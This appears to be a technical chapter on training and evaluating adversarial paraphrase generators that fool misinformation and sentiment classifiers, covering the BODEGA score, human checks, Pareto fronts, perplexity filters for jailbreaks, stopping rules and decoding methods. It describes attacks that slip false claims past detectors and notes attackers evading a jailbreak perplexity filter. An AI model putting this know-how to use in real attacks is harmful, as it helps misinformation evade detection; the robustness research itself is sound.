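*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduces a score that multiplies its components, called the BODEGA score. It is meant for attacks on classifiers that detect unreliable content, such as propaganda or rumours. The paper avoids fixed similarity thresholds because it is hard to say how many words an attacker can swap in a news story before the story loses its credibility. For an original $x$ and a changed text $x'$, the score is

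$$\text{BODEGA}(x,x') = \text{Con}\times\text{Sem}\times\text{Char}, \qquad \text{Char} = 1-\frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The score for each attack multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1. The confusion score, Con, is 1 if the victim model's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score, Sem, comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The character score falls as the number of edits rises, where edits are the fewest characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. If an attack flips the label of a 100-character text by replacing five characters, its character score is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. If BLEURT gives it 0.8, its total score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The overall result is the average over all attacked texts, with failed attacks counting as zero.

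A text that has lost its meaning entirely scores zero, even if it fools the victim model completely. Otherwise, multiplying the scores still lets attack strength make up for poor quality. Leaving the character score aside, an attack that succeeds on 40% of texts with a semantic score of 0.9 gets 0.36, the same as one that succeeds on 72% with a semantic score of 0.5. Doubling the success rate always makes up for halving the semantic score, and nobody has shown that readers would accept that trade-off.

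The character score suits attacks that change a few letters or words, but it penalises rewording. Turning "slow and dull" into "dull and slow" takes eight edits in 13 characters, which gives a score of 0.38. In the benchmark's tests on whole news articles, the reordering model of Iyyer and colleagues changed the victim's label 82% of the time, but its average BODEGA score was 0.00, with a character score of 0.02 and a semantic score of 0.09. To use BODEGA to decide when to stop training a paraphrasing generator, a developer would have to drop or replace the character score.

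BODEGA also has no term for fluency. One of the 20 highest-scoring attacks on a propaganda classifier changed "attempt to explain it away" to "attempt to explained it away".

### What people found when they read high-scoring texts

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* reports a manual check of the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of four tasks, all produced by a strong word-replacing attack against a weak classifier. Of these 80 texts, 82.5% counted as keeping the original meaning. None of the propaganda texts had changed significantly in meaning, but five of the 20 fact-checking texts and eight of the 20 rumour threads had. In one fact-checking text of more than 200 characters, the attack changed a single digit, moving the release year of *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. Such a change barely lowers the character score, even though it makes the claim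 false.

A 2024 shared task gave a much less favourable result. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, in which teams received classifiers and texts and had to fool the classifiers with small changes. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports how one team tried to maximise the BODEGA score. In an early step, the team allowed substitute words that fit less well and tried twice as many of them. Against one propaganda classifier, this raised the success rate from 69% to 80% and lowered the semantic score only from 0.68 to 0.67, so the BODEGA score rose from 0.43 to 0.49.

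The team's final attacks had automatic semantic scores between 0.68 and 0.86, but human annotators found that only 11% of the texts had kept their meaning. Lewoniewski and colleagues read a sample themselves and found that about half of the changes introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, for example by changing "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack".

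They offer two explanations. The first is that BLEURT may be less sensitive than a human reader. The second is that the benchmark averages its semantic score over sentences, while the annotators judged each text as a whole. The texts had six sentences on average. If an attack reverses the meaning of one sentence, which BLEURT scores at 0.4, and leaves the other five untouched at 1.0, the average is still 0.9, even though a reader who cares about the reversed sentence would say the text's meaning has changed.

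The 82.5% and 11% figures differ partly because people read different texts and applied different standards. The first check covered only the highest-scoring texts. It also accepted small changes of meaning, and larger ones if they affected only a few unimportant sentences, such as "east Aleppo" becoming "south Aleppo" in a long article. Without those two groups, the share falls from 82.5% to 56%. Roth and colleagues point out that such figures depend heavily on the instructions and on how lenient the judges are, and that there is no standard procedure.

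The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, which holds annotations from the shared task, falls between the two. Annotators judged by majority vote that 318 of its 680 texts (47%) had kept their meaning, 246 had changed it and 116 made no sense. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Careful readers often disagree about whether a changed text has kept its meaning, so a developer who uses human judgement as the standard needs several readers per text.

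Readers could also help to set the weights. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* suggests turning BODEGA into a weighted score, with different weights for each kind of text, and notes that finding the right weights or an acceptable threshold would take an annotation study. Multiplying the components without weights still leaves this work to do, because it is also a choice about how much of one component to trade for another.

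### Keeping the measures separate

A developer can also compare checkpoints without combining the measures. One checkpoint "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates form the Pareto front. Checkpoints A and B from the first example are both on the front, because B has the stronger attack and A has the better text. A third checkpoint with a confidence fall of 0.28, a similarity of 0.80, a language loss of 0.05 and a divergence of 0.9 is worse than A on all four measures, so the developer can discard it without choosing any weights.

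Neither study by Roth and colleagues plots its checkpoints this way, but results for eight attacks in the BODEGA benchmark illustrate the method. The figures below are averages over four victim models, using 416 sentences from the propaganda task.

| Attack | How it changes the text | Label changed | Semantic score | Queries per text | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | alters characters | 26% | 0.79 | 27 | 0.20 |
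| BERT-ATTACK | replaces words, using a language model | 72% | 0.69 | 76 | 0.46 |
| PWWS | replaces words, using a dictionary of synonyms | 74% | 0.67 | 132 | 0.46 |
| Genetic | combines and selects word replacements | 84% | 0.65 | 887 | 0.49 |
| TextFooler | replaces words with the same part of speech | 72% | 0.65 | 62 | 0.41 |
| SememePSO | searches for word replacements with a swarm of variants | 68% | 0.67 | 100 | 0.41 |
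| SCPN | reorders sentences | 54% | 0.38 | 12 | 0.11 |
| BAE | replaces or inserts words, using a language model | 21% | 0.71 | 33 | 0.14 |

On success and meaning alone, the first four attacks form the Pareto front. BERT-ATTACK dominates TextFooler, SememePSO and SCPN, and DeepWordBug dominates BAE. Genetic has the highest BODEGA score, but the front also shows the trade-offs of choosing it. Compared with BERT-ATTACK, Genetic's success rate is 12 points higher, but its semantic score is 0.04 lower and it needs more than ten times as many queries.

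A weighted sum may never select some of these options, whatever the weights. If the semantic score has a weight of 1, DeepWordBug scores highest when the weight on success is below about 0.22, BERT-ATTACK when it is between about 0.22 and 0.33, and Genetic when it is above about 0.33. PWWS never scores highest, because it lies just below the straight line between BERT-ATTACK and Genetic. Similarly, if a training run produces a checkpoint that is a useful compromise but lies below such a line, no choice of weights will select it, but a threshold at the right level can.

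The front becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If the developer also wants to keep the number of queries low, TextFooler and SCPN join the front, which then includes six of the eight attacks. With four or five measures of text quality, almost every checkpoint may be on the front. Noise can also put options on the front. PWWS is on it because it leads BERT-ATTACK by two points, or about eight sentences out of 416.

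The developer still has to choose one attack from the Pareto front. One way is to look at the front, set the lowest acceptable quality, and take the strongest attack that meets it. This is again a threshold, but the developer sets it knowing how much attack strength it gives up. As with picking a checkpoint, the developer should make this choice on the validation set, not the test set.

A Pareto front also doesn't correct errors in the scores it plots. If a text gets a semantic score of 0.9 even though one sentence now means the opposite of the original, the score is still too high when plotted on its own axis.

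### How far can automatic fluency measures be trusted?

The evidence on automatic fluency measures is mostly indirect, because none of the human checks above asked readers to rate fluency on its own. Most of the checks concerned labels or meaning. The closest was the shared task's "no sense" category, which covered 17% of the texts.

Perplexity depends on the model that computes it. A value of 60 from one language model may correspond to 90 from another, so a published limit means little unless the model is named. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* and add two more: adversarial texts can fool the model, because it is itself a neural network, and its score is hard to trace to particular word choices. Perplexity also favours predictable text. If a generator replaces a reviewer's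 unusual comparison with "the film is not very good", perplexity will probably fall even though the text has lost most of its content.

BARTScore depends on a model in the same way, and published examples from the multilingual study show that it can rank texts in the wrong order. The original review in these examples begins "I love". The ungrammatical attack mentioned earlier, "I not love that it keeps the wine cold", scored higher than the generator's "In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold!" on both fluency and similarity to the original, with similarity scores of 0.96 and 0.82. Roth and colleagues also give a third attack on the same review, "I doubt that it keeps the wine cold", which beat the generator's sentence on both measures too, with a fluency of −7.60 and a similarity of 0.92. Only the generator's sentence doesn't reverse the review's opinion, but all three attacks pass even the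 strict thresholds.

The French battery review shows the same problem. A rival attack produced the ungrammatical "vraiment bon mieux" (roughly "really good better"), yet its fluency score of −4.89 was better than the −6.74 for the generator's grammatical version. In a German tweet, the ranking was more reasonable. Two attacks turned a smiley into ":Roman" and scored −8.19, below the generator's −6.58, but −8.19 still passes the strict threshold. These three examples show that a text with an obvious mistake can pass at −9, but they can't establish an error rate because Roth and colleagues selected them as illustrations.

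**Acceptability classifiers**, such as the one among the English study's constraints, score the new sentence without comparing it with the original, so they can't detect missing content. One successful attack in the study ends "from EUR 59", where the original reads "from EUR 59.9 million". The shortened sentence is grammatical, but the amount is wrong. Roth and colleagues did not separately test how well the classifier works on text from a generator trained to satisfy it, and this can't be inferred from its accuracy on ordinary sentences.

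**N-gram perplexity** replaces the neural network with a table of counts. Boreiko and colleagues propose it as a fixed standard for comparing attacks on chat models. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams) in a collection of one trillion tokens from web pages, books, code and other sources. The probability of a token given the one before it is

$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

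where $C$ is the number of times the token or pair occurs. They add 1 to every pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is then

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The table stays the same whichever model is under attack, looking up a count takes little compute, and anyone can see which pair of tokens raised the score. On ordinary instructions, the scores correlated well with perplexity from Llama 2, a neural language model. This shows that the table-based score can replace neural perplexity, but Boreiko and colleagues did not compare either with human ratings of fluency.

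They set the perplexity limit at 38,276, which accepts 99.9% of ordinary text but also lets through a lot of awkward writing. Suppose each of the seven word pairs has a probability of 1 in 100, which gives a perplexity of 100. One misplaced word creates two strange pairs, and if each of those has a probability of 1 in 100 million, perplexity rises to about 5,200, still well under the limit. This limit can catch gibberish, but it is too loose to test grammar. A table of word pairs also can't detect errors that span several words, as in "the keys to the old cabinet is lost", where every pair of neighbouring words is ordinary.

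A stricter limit would reject more ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues also found that attackers who knew the limit could write successful attacks that stayed below it. An attack generator trained with this measure in its reward would probably learn to do the same.

The limit also works unevenly across languages, because the collection is officially English-only. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 test requests and found that their filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, but 26.3% of the Spanish translations, 29.0% of the German, 37.7% of the French and 68.7% of the Finnish. It rejected none of the Chinese or Korean ones, but it may accept garbled text in those languages just as readily, which this test couldn't show because it contained none. If the developer of a multilingual generator used the limit unchanged, about a third of ordinary French, German and Spanish text would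 be marked as unnatural, and the score would partly depend on which languages the validation set contained.

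## What rule turns the score into a decision to stop?

Most stopping rules compare each new validation score with earlier ones and end training once the score stops improving or starts to fall. Roth and colleagues used a different rule in each of their two studies of attack generators and did not compare either with an alternative. The rule determines how long a run lasts, but noise in the scores limits how well any rule can find the best checkpoint.

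Suppose a developer checks a generator after every epoch and gets these success rates, in percent: 30, 45, 60, 66, 64, 65, 63, 64, 62. The fourth checkpoint has the highest rate. The table shows when each of several rules would end the run.

| Rule | Procedure | Ends training at |
|---|---|---|
| Patience of 3 | stop after three checks in a row without a new best score | check 7 |
| Running median of all scores | stop when the newest score is below the median of all scores so far | check 9 |
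| Running median of five scores | stop when the newest score is below the median of the latest five | check 7 |
| Prechelt's GL, limit 5% | stop when the failure rate is more than 5% above its lowest value so far | check 5 |
| Prechelt's UP, two rises | stop when the failure rate rises at two checks in a row | no stop in nine checks |
| Fixed length | stop after a number of epochs chosen in advance | the chosen number |

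### Patience and the running median

A patience rule stops training after a set number of consecutive checks without a new best score. For the multilingual generator, Roth and colleagues calculated the stopping score every 24 batches and set the patience to 12. If patience counts checks, as it usually does, training would stop after 12 × 24 = 288 batches without improvement. Each batch held five reviews, so this is 1,440 reviews, or about 29% of one pass through the 5,000 in the training set. A run could therefore end before the generator had seen every review once. For example, if the best score came at check 20, training would stop at check 32, after 3,840 reviews.

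The same patience would mean something very different in the English study. That study checks the generator once per epoch, so twelve checks would cover twelve full passes through the training data.

The English study instead stops training when the success rate on the validation set falls below its running median. It also limits training to 100 epochs for film reviews and 200 for financial news. The news dataset is less than half the size of the film one, so the two limits allow a similar amount of training, about 297,000 and 274,000 paraphrases.

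Roth and colleagues don't specify how many past scores the median covers, and the example shows that the number can change the result. They also describe the rule differently in the main text, where training stops once the improvement in validation performance drops below a threshold. Taken literally, that version would end the example run at check 5, when the success rate falls from 66% to 64%.

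A median over all past scores reacts slowly after a long climb. Suppose the success rate rises by two points per check, from 2% to 80%, and then collapses to 50%. The median is 42%, so training continues. A patience rule would count the collapse as one check without improvement, just as it would count a slip to 79%.

### Prechelt's three criteria

In *Early Stopping* (1998), Prechelt tested 14 versions of three rules on small neural networks. His rules are designed for an error that should fall, so a developer applying them to attack success has to use the failure rate (100% minus the success rate).

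The GL rule, short for generalization loss, measures how far the validation error has risen above its lowest value so far:

$$GL(t)=100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)}-1\right)$$

Here $E_{va}(t)$ is the validation error after epoch $t$, and $E_{opt}(t)$ is the lowest validation error up to that point. Training stops when GL exceeds a limit. In the example, the failure rate is 34% at check 4 and 36% at check 5, so GL is 5.9. With a limit of 5, training stops there, while with a limit of 10 it continues until check 9.

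GL becomes very sensitive when attacks nearly always succeed. If the success rate falls from 95% to 94%, the failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, and GL is 20. GL also doesn't suit a weighted sum such as the multilingual stopping score, which has no natural zero, so a percentage change in it means little.

The PQ rule allows more generalization loss while the training error is still falling quickly, because further training may repair the loss. It divides GL by a measure of recent progress:

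$$P_k(t)=1000\left(\frac{\text{average training error over the last } k \text{ epochs}}{\text{lowest training error over the last } k \text{ epochs}}-1\right)$$

Prechelt used $k = 5$. Suppose GL is 5, and the training error over the last five epochs was 0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.44 and 0.42. Progress is 95, the quotient is 0.05, and training continues under a limit of 1. If the errors were 0.420, 0.419, 0.418, 0.417 and 0.416, progress would be 4.8, the quotient would be 1.04, and training would stop. An attack generator's training loss doesn't reliably track its progress, so a developer would need a substitute, such as the share of training paraphrases that earn no reward.

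The UP rule stops training when the validation error has risen over several successive five-epoch periods, however small each rise is. It can miss a slow decline when the error fluctuates. In the example, if we treat each check as the end of one period, the failure rate alternately rises and falls after the peak. It never rises twice in a row, so the rule doesn't stop training, even though the success rate drifts from 66% to 62%.

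None of the three rules is certain to end a run, so Prechelt also stopped training when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

In 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, the three families of rules showed only small systematic differences. How quickly a rule stopped training mattered more. Slower versions reduced the test error by about 4% on average, but took about four times as long. The fastest matched the best rule's result in about 60% of runs, and the slowest in about 80%.

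One of his validation curves shows why stopping is hard even with a single measure. It has 16 dips before serious overfitting begins at about epoch 400. A developer who stopped soon after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, would miss the lowest point, at epoch 205. But training until epoch 400 to find it would take about seven times as long and reduce the validation error by only 1.1%.

### A limit on KL divergence

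A developer can also set a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, measure the divergence regularly, and stop when it passes the limit. This takes little extra compute, because training with a KL penalty already calculates the divergence. The developer has to say whether the limit applies per token or per text, since 0.5 per token adds up to 10 over a paraphrase of 20 tokens.

The limit is hard to choose. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained language models of three sizes to write summaries that a reward model would score highly. With a KL penalty, their largest model trained stably while diverging only slightly, and they conclude that the useful amount of divergence varies with model size. They ran each setting only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says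 the amount of divergence also depends on the training method. It treats a very large divergence as a possible sign of a bug or a broken model, which supports using divergence as a warning sign more than as a precise stopping point.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, end a run if the growth rate of the KL divergence (its increase divided by its current value) stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps. They also end a run if the training reward keeps falling sharply or stays at zero. Abandoning unpromising settings early leaves time to try others. When they removed these rules, accuracy on a maths test fell from 88.2% to 86.4%.

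This rule can catch a run that becomes unstable, but it can miss steady drift. If the threshold is 5% per step and the divergence grows by 1% each step, the rule never ends the run, even though the divergence is about 20 times as large after 300 steps.

### Which checkpoint to keep

After a run ends, the developer still has to choose which checkpoint to keep. With a patience of 3, the example run ends at a checkpoint with a success rate of 63%, but the developer can keep the fourth checkpoint, which has a rate of 66%. This choice matters even more under the running-median rule, because a run that ends when a score falls below the median always ends on a checkpoint that did worse than usual.

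Prechelt always kept the weights with the lowest validation error, whichever rule ended the run. This requires only one spare copy of the model, which the developer overwrites whenever the score improves.

Saving every checkpoint takes more space, but it lets the developer stop training using one measure and choose a checkpoint later using another. A hundred checkpoints of the English generator would need about 89 gigabytes. The developer could, for example, stop training using a smooth score based on the victim's confidence, then choose a checkpoint by success rate and text quality.

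Keeping the best checkpoint also makes it safer to stop late than early, because training too long wastes compute but leaves the earlier checkpoint available, while stopping too early means the better checkpoint is never produced. The main risk of a longer run is that the developer has more noisy scores to choose from.

### How much of the score is noise?

A success rate measured on a limited number of texts has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent texts, it is

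$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 2.1 points with the English study's 367 validation reviews and 3.1 points with its 167 news items. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a measured 80% on the news items is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 86%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many texts. Generating more candidates per text raises the success rate but doesn't replace more texts.

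In the example, the last six success rates average 64%. With 367 reviews, the standard error at that rate is 2.5 points, so all six rates are within one standard error of the average. The generator may not have changed after the fourth check, and the fourth checkpoint may have ranked first by luck.

Comparisons between checkpoints are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because they use the same reviews. Suppose one checkpoint succeeds on 20 reviews where another fails, and fails on 10 where the other succeeds. It leads by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 if the developer had tested the two on separate sets of reviews. The lead is still less than two standard errors.

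Noise can make the patience rule stop too late and the running-median rule stop too early. Suppose the true success rate has levelled off, and each check is an independent noisy reading. After $n$ such checks, the chance that the next 12 bring no new record is $n/(n+12)$. When $n$ is 12, there is a 50% chance that luck alone produces a new best score and restarts the patience count. With a short window, the running-median rule will probably end the run within a few checks, because about half of all readings on a plateau fall below the plateau's median.

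Choosing the highest score also makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and independent errors of 2.1 points, the highest measured rate will average about 83%, or about 85% with 100 checkpoints. The inflation is smaller in practice because checkpoints share validation texts and neighbouring checkpoints often behave alike.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 completed runs that trained models on example answers to maths and commonsense questions. For each run, they split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that did best on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, with a 95% interval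 from −0.22 to 0.34.

In the maths runs, increasing the validation set from 32 questions to just over 300 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points. But the checkpoint chosen with the larger set was only 0.01 points more accurate than the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. These models trained for a fixed number of steps on questions with known answers. An attack generator's text may get much worse late in training, so keeping its last checkpoint is riskier. In both cases, the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is.

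Averaging scores from neighbouring checkpoints can reduce the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this on language models, using small training runs to predict which choices would work best in larger ones. Averaging improved the accuracy of these predictions by 2.4% across 30 tasks and also helped when a run stopped early. In the example, the three-check averages from check 3 onwards are 45, 57, 63.3, 65, 64, 64 and 63. With a patience of 3, training would stop at check 9 instead of check 7. The highest average covers checkpoints 4 to 6, so the developer still has to pick one of them.

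A developer can also measure the noise before setting a rule. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes evaluating the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model to see which tests gave unstable results. The Olmo 3 developers dropped several tests and switched from 1,000-question subsets to full test sets where available. For an attack generator, a developer could let one run continue well past its plateau and use the scatter of the later scores to set the patience.

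When two checkpoints of an attack generator have scores too close to tell apart, the earlier one is usually the better choice because its text is probably better.

### Variation between runs

Two runs with identical settings can also produce very different results if their random seeds differ. The seed affects which paraphrases the generator samples, and therefore which ones earn a reward and become more likely. Roth and colleagues found large differences between seeds for the English generator. They ran each setting three times and reported the run that did best on the validation set.

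Picking the best of three runs is a reasonable way to get a strong generator, but its success rate overstates what one run would usually achieve. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three runs will average about 8.5 points above a typical run. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the paper's table gives beam-search success rates of 85.5% for film reviews and 88.1% for financial news, while its text gives 61.9% and 82.0%. Roth and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the lower figures might be averages over several runs. For the multilingual generator, they reported the average of three seeds, which is a better guide to what another developer should expect.

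Because results vary by seed, starting a new run from a different seed may be a better use of compute than extending a poor run by 20 epochs.

### The cost of checking

Validating a generator can take more text than training it. At each validation check, the English generator writes 48 candidates for each of 367 reviews, or 17,616 texts, while it trains on only 2,972 paraphrases per epoch. Over 100 epochs, the checks produce almost 1.8 million candidates, all of which must be run through the victim model and the automatic quality checks.

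The method also generates 48 candidates for each training review to update the reward baseline, which adds 142,656 texts. The training method would need these texts under any stopping rule. These counts don't translate directly into time, because each training paraphrase also requires an update to the generator's weights. Runs took between about 4 and 64 hours, and Roth and colleagues suggest generating fewer validation paraphrases to speed them up.

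The multilingual schedule requires even more checking. After every 120 training examples, it generates 16 candidates for each of about 1,000 validation reviews, or about 16,000 texts. Running all 12 checks in the patience window takes about 192,000 texts.

A developer can save compute by checking less often, using fewer texts or generating fewer candidates. Checking every fifth epoch cuts the compute used for checks by 80%, but patience then has to be set to fewer checks to cover the same amount of training. Using a quarter of the texts doubles the standard error. One compromise is to use a small sample during training and then run the full check on the few highest-scoring checkpoints. The full scores should replace the earlier ones, since the small sample will have favoured some checkpoints by luck.

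*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose checkpoints without validation. The method scores each checkpoint by averaging the rewards already logged in the preceding training steps, counting only the questions on which the model was least certain. The paper reports that this usually matches or beats choosing by validation, but its detailed results are mixed. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters was trained on grade-school maths, the checkpoints chosen by validation averaged 52.5% on a competition test, against 50.8% for those chosen by the new method. The standard deviation across three seeds was 13.9 points for validation and 1.2 for the new method.

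This approach is harder to trust for an attack generator, because reward hacking would raise the logged rewards too.

### Keeping the test set out of the decision

In their 2022 abstract on the English generator, Roth and colleagues state that training stops once performance on the test set drops below a threshold. The full 2024 paper refers to the validation set instead, and lists separate training, validation and test sets. The abstract may be loosely worded, but the two procedures would give different results.

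Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%. If the developer picks the one with the highest validation score and then measures it on the test set, the result will average 80%, but picking the one with the highest test score will raise that average to about 83%, although the generator is no better. Using the test set only to decide when to stop inflates the result less, but the final figure still isn't an independent measurement.

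Overlap between datasets can cause a similar problem. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how language models handle implied meaning, removes from its selection set any question that also appears in the training data. It tests every checkpoint on the same fixed questions, which are separate from the final benchmarks. But it scores the answers with the same judge that supplies the training reward, and fresh questions don't correct that judge's errors.

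In their 2024 paper, Roth and colleagues examined the generator's tricks only on the training set, so the constraints they added didn't depend on the test texts. But to compare their generator with rival attacks, they chose the best of eight combinations of settings by their test results. This probably made little difference on film reviews, where both combinations that used beam search reached 85.5% and the next best reached 66.0%. It could have mattered more on financial news, where the best result was 88.1% and the next was 83.6%. With only 159 test items, the standard error there is about 2.6 points.

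## How does the way candidates are generated change the score?

A generator's score depends partly on the decoding method, the number of candidates and the rule for counting successes. Changing any of these can change which checkpoint scores highest.

### Sampling, beam search and diverse beam search

A generator writes one token at a time, and the decoding method turns its token probabilities into text.

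The simplest method samples each token according to its probability. This tends to produce incoherent text, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens whose small probabilities add up. If these tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each position, a text of 20 tokens has a 46% chance of containing at least one of them.

**Nucleus sampling** removes this tail before drawing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed the method, which works as follows at each position:

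1. Rank the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
3. Divide each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw one token at random from the set.

Suppose p is 0.95 and the generator gives "slow" a probability of 0.50, "dull" 0.30, "long" 0.16 and "purple" 0.03, with 0.01 spread over all other tokens. The first three add up to 0.96, so the program keeps only those and draws "slow" with probability 0.52, "dull" with 0.31 and "long" with 0.17. The set may contain only one token when the generator is nearly certain of what comes next, and can contain about a thousand when many continuations are plausible.

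Developers can also adjust the randomness with a temperature $t$:

$$P(w)=\frac{\exp(u_w/t)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(u_{w'}/t)}$$

Here $u_w$ is the raw score that the generator gives to token $w$. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If one token is four times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is 5.1 times as probable at 0.85 and 3.3 times as probable at 1.15.

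**Beam search** looks for the most probable texts without using randomness. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams. At each step, it extends every beam with every possible token and keeps the results with the highest total probability. The table shows a search with two beams.

| Step | Extensions and their probabilities | Beams kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "this" 0.50, "the" 0.40, "a" 0.10 | "this", "the" |
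| 2 | "this film" 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, "this movie" 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175, "this story" 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, "the film" 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, "the plot" 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | "the film", "this film" |
| 3 | "the film drags" 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.216, "the film crawls" 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.144, "this film drags" 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, "this film bores" 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | "the film drags", "the film crawls" |

Always taking the most probable next word would have produced "this film drags", with a probability of 0.12. Beam search finds a text almost twice as probable. (Some attacks that have no generator also use beam search, but they search over word substitutions in the original text.)

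Both final texts begin with "the film", and the beam that began with "this" has disappeared. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, point out that most of the finished texts tend to grow from a single strong beam, so they differ only slightly. **Diverse beam search**, their alternative, divides the beams into groups. The first group runs an ordinary beam search. Each later group subtracts a penalty from the log probability of a token that earlier groups have already used. In the simplest version, the score of a token $w$ at a given position is

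$$\log P(w) - \lambda\, c(w)$$

where $c(w)$ is the number of times earlier groups chose $w$ at that position, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With $\lambda = 1$, each earlier use of a token multiplies its probability by about 0.37. Suppose the example has two groups of one beam each, and the first group produces "this film drags". For the second group, the value of "this" falls from 0.50 to 0.18, so the group picks "the" at 0.40. The value of "film" falls from 0.90 to 0.33, but the group still picks it because "plot" is only at 0.10. The value of "drags" then falls from 0.60 to 0.22, so the group picks "crawls" at 0.40. The two results, "this film drags" and "the film crawls", differ in two words instead of one.

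The penalty can also force bad choices. If ten earlier groups have chosen "film", its value drops from 0.90 to about 0.00004, and almost any other word will score higher. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that very strong penalties produced ungrammatical text, and that values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most of their tasks, which included image captions and translation. They got the best results with one beam per group when they judged each list by its best item.

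### The four-way comparison

Roth and colleagues compared four decoding methods for their English generator, each producing 48 candidates per text:

- nucleus sampling, with p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1;
- beam search with 48 beams;
- "low-diversity" beam search, with six groups of eight beams;
- "high-diversity" beam search, with 48 groups of one beam.

Both diverse methods used a penalty of 1. During training, every generator sampled its paraphrases at a temperature of either 0.85 or 1.15. The table gives the success rate on the test texts, in percent, for the best of three runs with all the constraints applied.

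| Texts and generator | Sampling | Beam search | Low-diversity beam search | High-diversity beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, untrained | 30.6 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Film reviews, trained at 0.85 | 41.8 | 85.5 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| Film reviews, trained at 1.15 | 46.8 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 37.3 |
| Financial news, untrained | 20.8 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 21.4 |
| Financial news, trained at 0.85 | 72.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 76.1 |
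| Financial news, trained at 1.15 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 79.9 | 77.4 |

Before training, sampling succeeded on roughly twice as many texts as beam search. After training, beam search did better on both datasets, by a wide margin on film reviews and a much smaller one on financial news.

A likely explanation is that an ordinary paraphraser's most probable outputs are faithful paraphrases, which rarely fool the victim model. The few outputs that do fool it are less probable, so a method that explores more widely has a better chance of finding one. Training the paraphraser makes successful attacks more probable, until many are among the high-probability outputs that beam search favors.

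Sampling also wastes attempts when the probability is concentrated on a few texts. If one paraphrase has a probability of 0.6, about 29 of 48 draws will be copies of it. Beam search never keeps the same token sequence twice, so it moves on to the next most probable text. Roth and colleagues found that sampling gave the fewest distinct candidates.

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives lower figures for beam search, 61.9% on film reviews and 82.0% on news items. The table's figures are consistent with single runs, because they correspond to 307 of the 359 test reviews and 140 of the 159 news items, but the lower figures don't correspond to any whole number of texts. If the lower figures are averages over three runs that include the best one, the other two runs on film reviews averaged about 50%.

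That much variation between seeds makes most of the smaller differences hard to interpret. On film reviews, raising the training temperature lowered the high-diversity result by 29 points and raised the low-diversity result by 14. Nothing in the methods obviously explains these opposite changes, which could be due to chance variation between seeds.

### What the comparison can't separate

Each combination had its own training runs, so the results after training don't compare the four decoding methods on the same generator. The decoding method produced the validation candidates, so it affected when training stopped. It also produced the candidates whose average reward became the baseline for the next round.

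Suppose a sampled training paraphrase gets a reward of 5. Training makes it more likely if the validation candidates for that review averaged 4, but less likely if a different decoding method produced candidates that averaged 8. Over many paraphrases these effects should largely cancel out, but a baseline far from the usual reward makes individual updates noisier.

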